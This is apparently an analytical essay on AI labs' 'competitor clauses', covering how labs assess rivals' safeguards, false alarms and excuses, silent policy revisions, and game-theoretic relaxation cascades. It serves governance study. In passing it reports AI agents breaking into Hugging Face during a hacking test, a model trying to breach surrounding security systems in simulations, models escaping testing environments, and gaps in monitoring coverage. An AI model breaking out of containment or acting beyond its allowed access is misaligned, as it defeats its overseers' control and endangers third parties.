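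A rival's researcher might also find a model strict or permissive depending on the account they use. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives approved testers and defenders access to more advanced cyber abilities. Some safeguards work only after the model has answered. OpenAI's framework allows for monitoring that catches a malicious user before the harm becomes unacceptable, even if the model has already given some help. A researcher who stops after one dangerous answer won't learn whether the company would have closed the account the next day.

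Incidents can mislead in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. A competitor could reasonably have taken this as evidence that OpenAI's products were poorly protected, but OpenAI says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. It later simulated the same environment using models without their cyber safeguards, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Quoting the 56 per cent without mentioning that the safeguards were absent makes the released product look much worse than it is.

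A rival's protections can also be worse than they look. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not previously covered all the training and other internal work in which its models used tools. Security against theft of the weights is equally hard to observe, and companies have good reason not to describe it in detail, because attackers could read the description.

Even a lab that knew all of a rival's safeguards would have to decide whether they were as good as its own. OpenAI's clause refers to safeguards "comparable" to the ones it has committed to, and Anthropic's former clause to "equivalent" measures, but neither company defined its term. Requiring the same measures would be unfair to a rival that blocks harmful answers with a filter instead of training the model to refuse, because different techniques can be equally effective, as Williams and colleagues point out. Requiring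 the same results would make more sense, but both companies would have to measure attack success rates in the same way. Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

OpenAI's reference to what it has "committed to" suggests comparing the labs' promises, so a rival with strong protections but a vague policy might fail the comparison. At the Critical level, there would be very little to compare, because OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not specify any safeguards for it. A lab comparing a rival's safeguards with OpenAI's at that level would have to use the safeguards OpenAI actually applied to Astra.

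Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison without using the word "comparable". Its April 2026 framework lists the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models among the factors for deciding whether a release is acceptable. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It may also accept its own security as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, though outsiders can hardly see how well those models are secured.

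### What companies publish, and when

A lab depends on its rivals' safety reports for anything it cannot test itself, and companies have largely set their own rules for these reports. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but to describe the safeguards only for models beyond its High threshold. If it judges a model to be below High, it can leave the safeguards out, and a competitor that rates the same model High may wrongly assume that there are none.

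Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Its last full account of its safeguards can therefore be about seven months old just before a new report appears. It also analyses significantly more capable models separately when it releases them, so this delay mainly affects information about older models and changes to their protections. Anthropic may remove details from the public version for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons. It expects that in some cases outsiders "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions", and promises an external review if a report they cannot assess covers a highly capable model.

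Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. If a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform government authorities where this would help. It makes no similar promise to competitors, who would need the information to avoid misjudging the release.

The record on Astra shows how long the gaps can last even when a company is fairly open.

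| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its finding that Astra might be Critical | Any test scores |
| 18 August | Its pause in some training, and its new monitoring and security rules | The technical report on the Hugging Face incident, promised for the following weeks, and further details of the monitoring |
| 1 September | Its conclusion that Astra was Critical, with selected test results | The full system card, the safety report that accompanies a model |
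| 3 September | The system card, on the day of Astra's release | Results on newer versions of some alignment tests |

The system card came 27 days after the first announcement. According to the card, OpenAI added to it on 22 September with results for Astra on updated versions of some of the alignment tests, and a week later with an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). A rival that had assessed Astra on the day of release would have had to recheck some of its work before the end of the month.

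OpenAI deserves some credit for making its doubts public the morning after reaching them, which it had no obligation to competitors to do. A company that said nothing until release would have looked more careful throughout August. If labs judge each other by what they disclose, the most open company will give its rivals the most evidence against it.

Late disclosure matters most in ordinary launch decisions, when a lab wants to release its own model this week and has to rely on what rivals have published so far.

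### Would lowering one's own safeguards leave the total risk unchanged?

Even if the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, the lab must still show that loosening its own safeguards would add little harm. Neither OpenAI's "meaningfully" nor the "small" in Anthropic's former clause is defined numerically, so the lab would have to set its own limit on added harm and then work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, without exceeding it.

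For misuse, the argument for loosening safeguards after a rival's unprotected release depends on all attackers being able to switch to the rival's model. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon with AI help, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with an unprotected model. Lab B has released one, but only 30 of the 100 know about it and can run it. The other 70 try lab A's more famous model, whose safeguards stop them. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.3. If A now removes its safeguards because attackers can already get help elsewhere, all 100 get help and the expected number rises to 1. These numbers are invented, but removing the safeguards increases the expected number of attacks whenever some attackers depend on the better-known model.

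The argument also assumes that attackers gain nothing from combining models. Williams and colleagues doubt this, citing a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. An attacker might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong, well-protected model, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weak, unprotected one. In that case, a rival's careless release makes the lab's own safeguards more valuable, because they stop the attacker from getting help with the rest of the task. Staying more protective than the rival, as OpenAI has promised to do, would not remove this problem.

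The argument fails more clearly for harm that a model causes by itself, because there is no fixed group of attackers who will do the same damage whichever model they choose. Williams and colleagues suppose that one poorly controlled model carries a 1 per cent chance that humans lose control of it. A second such model from another company could roughly double that chance. If both models escaped, they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than either alone.

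Williams and colleagues find a precedent for the marginal-risk argument in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen would introduce a new danger. But these laboratories are under strict official oversight, so someone other than the newcomer can check whether the others have the virus and how they contain it.

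Williams and colleagues also describe a legal difficulty, using the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other mines did not. Some courts would hold every mine liable anyway. An AI company that had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor might be in a worse position, since it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the country.

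A lab can assess a rival's model most easily when the rival has published its weights. The lab can then download the model, train away its refusals and test it almost as thoroughly as its own. Attackers can also train away the refusals, so the lab can largely conclude that the model is poorly protected. But running an open model takes computing power and technical skill, and Williams and colleagues think that switching may be relatively hard for people used to a closed one. So even a lab that is confident an open model is high-risk and poorly protected has reason to doubt that its own safeguards have become pointless.

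### How many alarms would be right?

The effect of these errors depends on how common high-risk, poorly protected releases are. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of rival releases, and a lab flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. Out of 100 releases, the lab would on average flag 8 of the 10 that are high-risk and poorly protected, and 13.5 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 21.5 alarms, or about 37 per cent, would be right.

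Most alarms are false even when an assessment catches 80 per cent of careless releases and clears 85 per cent of careful ones. Careful releases are nine times as common, so the 15 per cent of them that are wrongly flagged outnumber the careless releases that are caught. If a lab's rivals made 20 releases in a year, it would raise about four alarms, and between two and three of them would be false.

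A second assessment helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table shows how often a release is actually careless after one alarm and after two, for different overall shares of careless releases.

| Share of releases that are truly careless | Correct after one alarm | Correct after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 37% |
| 10% | 37% | 76% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% |

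Requiring two alarms raises the share of careless releases that a lab misses from 20 to 36 per cent. Under OpenAI's clause, this does the public no harm. But two assessments are often less independent than they seem. Two news articles about the same company briefing can repeat the same mistake, and two sets of tests on the same public version of a model will miss the same hidden safeguards.

If 10 per cent of releases are careless, the lab would have to cut its false alarm rate from 15 per cent to about 1 per cent for a single alarm to be right nine times out of ten. That might be possible for a model with open weights. It seems out of reach for a closed model, whose developer keeps some of its safeguards secret, unless the developer helps.

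The first column of the table is also a matter of opinion, since nobody knows how many rival releases are careless. Two labs can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about a model because they started with different views of their rivals. A lab that assumes 30 per cent of rival releases are careless should give an alarm a 70 per cent chance of being right, nearly twice the figure for a lab that assumes 10 per cent. If a company underrates its competitors' safeguards, as Williams and colleagues fear, weak evidence will convince it much more easily.

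## Can an honest mistake be told apart from an excuse?

These estimates assume that a lab wants to know the truth about its rivals. But safeguards are expensive, and a lab that wants to drop them for commercial reasons can use a rival's release as a public excuse.

Suppose lab A announces that lab B has released a dangerous model without proper protection, and that A will therefore monitor its own users less closely. A may have tested B's model well and be right. It may have missed a classifier that B keeps secret. Or it may have decided months ago that monitoring cost too much, and waited for a release it could blame. The announcement would read the same in each case. A can refuse to publish its evidence because successful jailbreaks would help attackers. This is a good reason, but a lab with no evidence could also give it. B can deny the accusation, but to prove A wrong it would have to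 describe protections that it also keeps secret to avoid helping attackers.

A lab can also mislead itself by repeating an assessment until it raises an alarm. In the earlier example, an assessment wrongly flagged 15 per cent of careful releases. Suppose a lab accepts any alarm at once, but repeats the assessment up to twice when it finds nothing wrong. If the errors are independent, the lab will flag about 39 per cent of careful releases, and the share of its alarms that are right will fall from 37 to 22 per cent. Nobody has lied, and an outsider who saw only the test that raised the alarm would find no fault with it.

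### How a few excuses spoil every alarm

Suppose, as before, that 10 per cent of releases are careless, and that an honest lab flags 80 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the rest. Other labs want to relax their safeguards anyway and announce a breach after every rival release. Outsiders have to judge each announcement without knowing which kind of lab made it.

| Share of labs that use any release as an excuse | Announcements in which the rival really was careless | Announcements that come from excuse-makers |
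|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 20% | 23% | 54% |
| 50% | 15% | 82% |

If one lab in five is an excuse-maker, those labs produce more than half of all announcements. If half of all labs are excuse-makers, an announcement raises the chance that the accused rival was careless from 10 to only 15 per cent, so it is weak evidence. The example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a lab needs only one excuse and would sensibly pick the release that looks worst.

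Rivals have no good way to respond to these announcements. If one lab in five makes excuses, a company that trusts every announcement will be wrong 77 per cent of the time, and may lower its own safeguards or blame a careful competitor. If it ignores them all, it will miss the 23 per cent that are true, including any warning that a dangerous model has been released without safeguards. Honest labs that expect nobody to believe them also have less reason to pay for careful tests of rivals' models or to publish the results, so a larger share of the remaining announcements will be excuses.

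### When a report can be trusted

In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, published proofs that patient players can cooperate even when each has private evidence it might lie about, if they regularly announce what they have seen. Players have no reason to lie if their future is arranged so that each one's own payoff does not depend on what it reports.

The payment scheme in Wolitzky's notes shows why this condition matters. A firm with a bad signal paid its partner 1.25, just enough to deter cheating. But if only firm B can see the evidence about firm A, and B receives 1.25 whenever it reports a bad signal, B will always report one. A then pays whether or not it cheated, so the payment no longer deters cheating. If the money goes to a third firm instead, B gains nothing by lying, and the payment deters A again.

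With only two firms, the money has to go to someone outside the pair, such as a charity. Each firm then loses an average of 0.125 per period to false alarms, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the agreement is worth 8.75 to each instead of 10. The firms can reduce this waste by reporting less often. If B collects evidence for two periods, and A pays 12.5 only if both signals were bad, the average loss falls by half and cheating is still unprofitable. But 12.5 is more than A can expect to earn from the whole agreement, so A would leave rather than pay. Delayed reporting therefore works only if the firms are more patient.

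A competitor clause resembles the version in which B keeps the money, because a lab that reports a careless rival may lower its own safeguards and save money and computing power. The lab gains more from a false report when the safeguards cost more, so its accusations are least believable at the highest levels of danger, where safeguards cost the most.

OpenAI's conditions reduce this gain. The company has to admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, so an invocation would probably hurt its reputation somewhat and save it only part of the expense. If the harm and the savings balanced, OpenAI's payoff would not depend on its report, as the theory requires, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they do.

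A lab that accused a rival but kept its own safeguards would be easier to believe, because it would save nothing by making the accusation. It might still gain customers from the rival. The frontier labs all compete with one another, so none is as neutral as the third firm in the example.

Observers already look for a commercial motive when labs talk about danger. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for labs to slow down or pause on 4 June, days after reportedly filing confidentially to go public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Restraint can attract the same suspicion. Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its six-week delay on 30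 November, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A company can profit from saying something true, so the warnings may still be sincere, but sincerity is hard to prove when an insincere company would have reason to say the same thing.

### No public invocation so far

As of 5 December 2026, no lab appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, since it has promised to announce any adjustment made under it. Anthropic's former clause also came with a promise to acknowledge the risk openly. The lack of announcements is much weaker evidence about provisions that don't require one, such as Meta's and Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models, or OpenAI's consideration of rivals in ordinary launch decisions.

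OpenAI could have blamed its rivals when it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their testing environments that summer. But the reasons Constantin reports concern OpenAI's own models, namely Astra's possible cyber capability and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model responsible for the break-in because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then added safeguards. This does not suggest a company waiting for someone to blame, though it is only one case and the new framework may still change the clause.

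Nobody has invoked a clause, perhaps because no rival has met the conditions, because the admission is too embarrassing, or because labs have easier ways to do what they want. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is too vague to constrain the company much, in which case OpenAI would rarely need an exception. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a careless rival, but still approves of the clause. One reason is that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which a lab without a clause might hide.

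### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company can also rewrite its own policy without any evidence about a rival's release. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not adequately protect its models. It cited competitors, although by its own account careless rivals were not yet setting the pace.

The first of the three reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. It had expected them to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available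 by the time they finish.

The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first, and that one company on its own might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

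None of these reasons depends on a particular rival's release. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competition when he told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A general expectation that rivals will race ahead is much harder to disprove than a false alarm about one rival, which better evidence can correct, so it would also serve better as an excuse.

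According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because this would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI saw three options for the company. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return. GovAI preferred the last option, although its first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative. It also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

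GovAI's main worry about other companies was that they would use Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like Anthropic's new risk reports. Many of these companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A lab that wanted weaker commitments could then cite the rewrite as its reason, even though no dangerous release had taken place.

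The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected the arguments of critics and defenders. The critics mostly complained about broken promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for making the promise. Thezvi expects other companies' behaviour to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead however great the risk.

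Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy as an improvement. He thinks companies cannot sensibly fix precise thresholds years in advance, and that doing so led to poor priorities. He also conceded that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they were. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm.

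Thomas says that staff across the company could read early discussions of a policy like the new one by January 2025. This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented its reasons in February 2026 to suit an upcoming release. It also means that for about a year the public relied on a commitment that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing.

Anthropic has restrained itself since then. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. In the essay announcing the November delay, quoted by Johnson, he described "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Yet Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued in June that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several labs that could verify one another's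 restraint.

These positions are compatible if the argument about competitors applies to pauses of years, not weeks. Critics can reply that competition evidently allows more restraint than the company suggested in February. The blogger has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause at significant cost to itself. A six-week delay during which its shares rose probably does not meet that standard, though an extension might. On balance, the record suggests that Anthropic sincerely changed its mind in a direction that also suited it commercially, which is the hardest case for outsiders to judge.

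### Changes that companies did not point out

Anthropic at least announced its most important change. Companies also change many smaller commitments, which their announcements often omit. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) has since measured how often a company's own account of a revision leaves out what changed.

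Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. He compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covers, when it applies or how strongly it binds the company. Replacing "will" with "may" would count, but rewording a sentence without changing its force would not.

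He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Under his strict standard, a change was silent if the reader would not learn this. Under his lenient standard, it was silent only if the company didn't mention the kind of commitment that had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these rates cover the other eight.

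| Finding | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Silent share of all material changes (392) | 64% | 30% |
| Silent share of weakened, removed or relocated commitments (187) | 70% | 33% |
| Silent share of strengthened commitments (54) | 52% | 30% |

Many of the silent changes were small, but some were not. In 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In 2025 it kept only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, though item 11 listed its new competitor clause. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were ready, and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. So Anthropic had already weakened part of the commitment without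 announcing it before its removal caused the outcry in 2026.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 entirely new commitments are included, the share falls to about 48 per cent of all material changes. Companies have therefore added a good deal while loosening much of what they had already promised, and we cannot tell from a count whether the new commitments are worth as much as the old.

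The measurements have several weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Claude models did the first pass and all the independent checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample, they agreed well with him on what had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Their agreement on that point was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, which is the difference between the 64 per cent and 30 per cent rates. Counting by section instead of by commitment also lowers the strict rate to 49 per cent. Nobody has made the same measurement for other industries' standards, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

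The omissions may be oversights. Zhu takes this explanation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and found that specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing all of its departures from the rules. Similarly, people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and may miss individual commitments that changed along the way.

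Honest mistakes alone would not explain why companies omitted weakenings more often than improvements. Zhu thinks this pattern better fits a theory that organisations display their rules to outsiders and say less about how they depart from them. He does not infer any intention to deceive, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about what they have added. The gap is also fairly modest. Companies omitted 130 of the 187 weakenings, and would have omitted 97 if they had left out weakenings only as often as improvements. On the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, which means that companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear how it had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, when it had removed a numerical example, a doubling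 of the pace of AI progress, from one of them.

Most of the omissions were therefore probably ordinary mistakes, with some tendency to describe good news more clearly than bad. Rivals can find these changes by comparing the published texts, as Zhu did, but the texts don't show why a company made them.

The law does not yet help much in telling the two apart. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. The share of changes made silently was 60 per cent in the three revisions before the Californian law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would catch honest oversights and make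 omissions suspicious, but a company could still give a convenient reason for each change on the list.

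## How does one misread release spread to every lab?

If one lab loosened its safeguards because of a mistake or an excuse, the damage would be limited as long as its rivals kept theirs. But several rivals have rules that depend on other companies' safeguards, so one lab's lowered safeguards can lead others to lower theirs. This sequence is called a relaxation cascade. A single false alarm can start one, and false alarms become more likely as more labs watch each other.

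Suppose, using invented numbers, that five labs each release one careful model per cycle and assess the other four labs' releases, making 20 assessments in all. If each assessment has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a release was not careful, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 33 per cent in one cycle and 70 per cent over three. Even these figures are optimistic, because if the labs wrongly flagged 15 per cent of careful releases, as in the earlier example, a false alarm would occur in 96 per cent of cycles.

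This calculation assumes that the watchers make mistakes independently, but they read many of the same news articles and system cards. Suppose instead that each release has a 2 per cent chance of producing misleading public evidence, and that all four watchers then believe it. The chance of a false alarm in a cycle falls to about 10 per cent, because there are now five chances of an error instead of 20. But each misleading release alarms four labs at once, so the average number of alarms stays at 0.4 per cycle. The four labs would also seem to confirm one another, although they had all read the same article.

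### From one alarm to five

Suppose lab A misreads lab B's release and lowers its own safeguards in response. If A has a clause like OpenAI's, it must announce the change, so lab C can learn that A now requires less protection without testing a closed model or guessing at hidden classifiers. OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation makes A's mistake less likely, but it is much less of an obstacle to C following A, because A really has lowered its safeguards.

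If one lab relaxed its safeguards, other companies' rules could lead them to relax theirs without any announcement. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors could end, and Google DeepMind could become more willing to accept weak safeguards on its own releases.

A cascade could even start without anyone misreading a release. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release a model below its critical threshold. Meta might therefore follow its policy and still release a model with fairly weak safeguards, and competitors that use Meta's models as a baseline might weaken their own safeguards.

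A cascade spreads further when the labs follow each other more readily. Suppose that whenever one of the five labs lowers its safeguards, each lab that has not yet done so follows with a fixed probability.

| Chance that a lab follows each lab that lowers its safeguards | Cascade stops with the first lab | Cascade reaches all five | Average number of labs that end up lowering safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
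| 10% | 66% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 41% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 24% | 26% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 4.4 |

The chance of a complete cascade rises much faster than the chance that any one lab follows another, because each lab that joins puts pressure on all those that remain. If the chance of one lab following another is 20 per cent, a cascade usually stops after one or two labs, while at 50 per cent it usually reaches every lab.

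Nobody knows the real figure. The other labs' restraint after the Hugging Face break-in suggests it may be fairly low, but OpenAI had added safeguards, so its rivals had no loosening to copy.

### Tit for tat with mistakes

In the example above, each lab lowers its safeguards at most once, but two labs could also keep reacting to each other. Game theorists have studied this problem with a strategy called tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1984, in which players saw each other's moves exactly.

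Now suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, sometimes do the opposite of what they intend. Each round has four possible outcomes: both cooperate, only A cooperates, only B cooperates, or both defect. The table shows what follows each outcome.

| Last round | Next round if neither makes a mistake | If one makes a mistake | If both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
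| Only A cooperated | Only B cooperates | Both cooperate or both defect, with equal chances | Only A cooperates |
| Only B cooperated | Only A cooperates | Both cooperate or both defect, with equal chances | Only B cooperates |
| Both defected | Both defect | Only one cooperates | Both cooperate |

A single mistake ends mutual cooperation, and the players then take turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. That second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as back to cooperation. A switch from any outcome to any other is exactly as likely as the switch back, so in the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each player therefore cooperates half the time, and as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes, they earn no more than two players who choose at random.

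This result does not depend on the error rate, so rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that a player cooperates is still 68 per cent in round 50 and 57 per cent in round 100. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the performance of tit for tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar result for a class of simple strategies that react only to the other player's last move. Without errors, repeated play strongly favours cooperation among these strategies, but any error removes this advantage.

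Labs will not play 100 rounds, so the error rate matters more to them than the long-run result suggests. After ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate 91 per cent of the time if the error rate were 1 per cent, but only 55 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent.

### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity, which he found possible without exposing a player to exploitation. Suppose both players forgive one defection in ten. With 1 per cent errors, a player then cooperates 99 per cent of the time after a cooperative move and 10.8 per cent of the time after a defection. The long-run share of cooperation, x, must satisfy

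x = 0.99x + 0.108(1 − x)

which gives about 92 per cent instead of 50. If the players forgive one defection in three, it is 97 per cent. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a computer tournament with noise and found that effective strategies generally cooperated more than their partners did, while tit for tat performed rather poorly. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes another form of forgiveness, which people also used in the noisy laboratory games: retaliating only after two defections in a row.

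Forgiving too many defections invites cheating. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives exact limits for a game in which players move in turn, as labs do when they release models at different times. If cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, stable cooperation requires an error rate below 25 per cent. With a 5 per cent error rate, a player should forgive no more than about 44 per cent of defections. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, the successful strategies return to cooperation quickly after a mistake without letting defectors exploit them too much.

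A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistakes. Suppose A defects by accident and B retaliates in the next round. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would answer B's retaliation with another defection. A contrite A knows that it was at fault and keeps cooperating, so both players cooperate again one round later. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise. Against players who have adapted, contrition restores cooperation faster than generosity does, and without the risk of exploitation.

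Contrition would help labs less, because it works only if the player who made the mistake knows about it. A lab that has misread a rival thinks its own relaxation was justified. If the rival relaxes its safeguards in response, the lab will see that as a second breach. For contrition to work, the rival would first have to convince the lab that it had misread the rival's behavior.

A player who never forgives a defection can do badly even without noise. In the two noiseless tournaments described in Axelrod's *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000), permanent retaliation finished seventh of 14 and then 52nd of 62. In the second, it was the worst of the 39 strategies that never defected first. It suffered because its opponents sometimes defected to see what would happen. With noise, it would be even more dangerous, because one mistaken signal would end cooperation for good. The labs' open-ended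 competitor clauses are closer to this strategy than to tit for tat.

Mistakes also last longer when players react slowly. Axelrod defines the time between moves as the time a player needs to notice a change and respond to it, which might be a week for companies setting prices and a year for countries in an arms race. If two labs took three months to notice and respond each time, four rounds of retaliation would last a year.

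### A rule that only goes down

In a prisoner's dilemma, players either cooperate or defect, but a lab can lower its safeguards a little at a time. Suppose two labs both start at 100 on a protection scale from 0 to 100. Each follows a simple version of OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the careless rival. If a lab sees that its rival is less protected, it may cut its own protection to five points above the level it sees. After a cut, the lab never raises its protection again.

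| What happens | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| A misreads B's protection as 80 and cuts its own | 85 | 100 |
| B sees A correctly and follows | 85 | 90 |
| B later misreads A's protection as 65 and cuts its own | 85 | 70 |
| A sees B correctly and follows | 75 | 70 |

After two mistakes, both labs have lost at least a quarter of their protection, although neither broke its rule or tried to undercut the other. Each made its cut when it was more protective than its rival appeared to be, but two labs cannot both be more protective than each other at the same time.

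The condition does limit the damage from a single mistake. After the third row, A is at 85 and B at 90. If A then reads B correctly, it can't cut again, because five points above B is 95 and A is already below that. The decline stops until one of the labs makes a new mistake.

New mistakes push protection down even if the labs overrate each other as often as they underrate each other. Suppose that in each cycle each lab has a 10 per cent chance of underrating its rival's protection by 20 points and a 10 per cent chance of overrating it by 20 points. The errors average zero, but a lab cuts its own protection when it underrates its rival and does nothing when it overrates it. On average, the pair loses about 2.5 points of protection per cycle, or about 25 points in ten cycles.

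The labs recover from a mistake if the rule also works upwards, so that each lab always sets its protection five points above what it sees, up to the maximum of 100. After A's first mistake, A is at 85 and B drops to 90. A then sees 90 and rises to 95, B rises to 100, and then A does too. After these four moves, both labs are back at 100, where they started. A later mistake would lower their protection for a while, but the losses would not add up.

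Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested almost the same rule on people. Their 184 participants played 53 rounds in which they could give a partner between 0 and 10 coins, each worth twice as much to the partner. The partner was a computer program, which in one version gave back what it had last received and in the other gave one coin more. In eight of the rounds, the experimenters took two coins away from what the participant or the program had meant to give, or alternately from each. Participants knew this could happen, but not when it happened to the other side.

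With the exactly matching partner, people gave 7.6 coins on average without these disturbances and between 4.6 and 5.5 with them. They also thought worse of the partner when the disturbances occurred. With the generous partner, they gave about 6.8 coins without disturbances and between 6.3 and 6.8 with them. The partner's one extra coin was enough to offset the disturbances, but generosity had no clear advantage when there were none.

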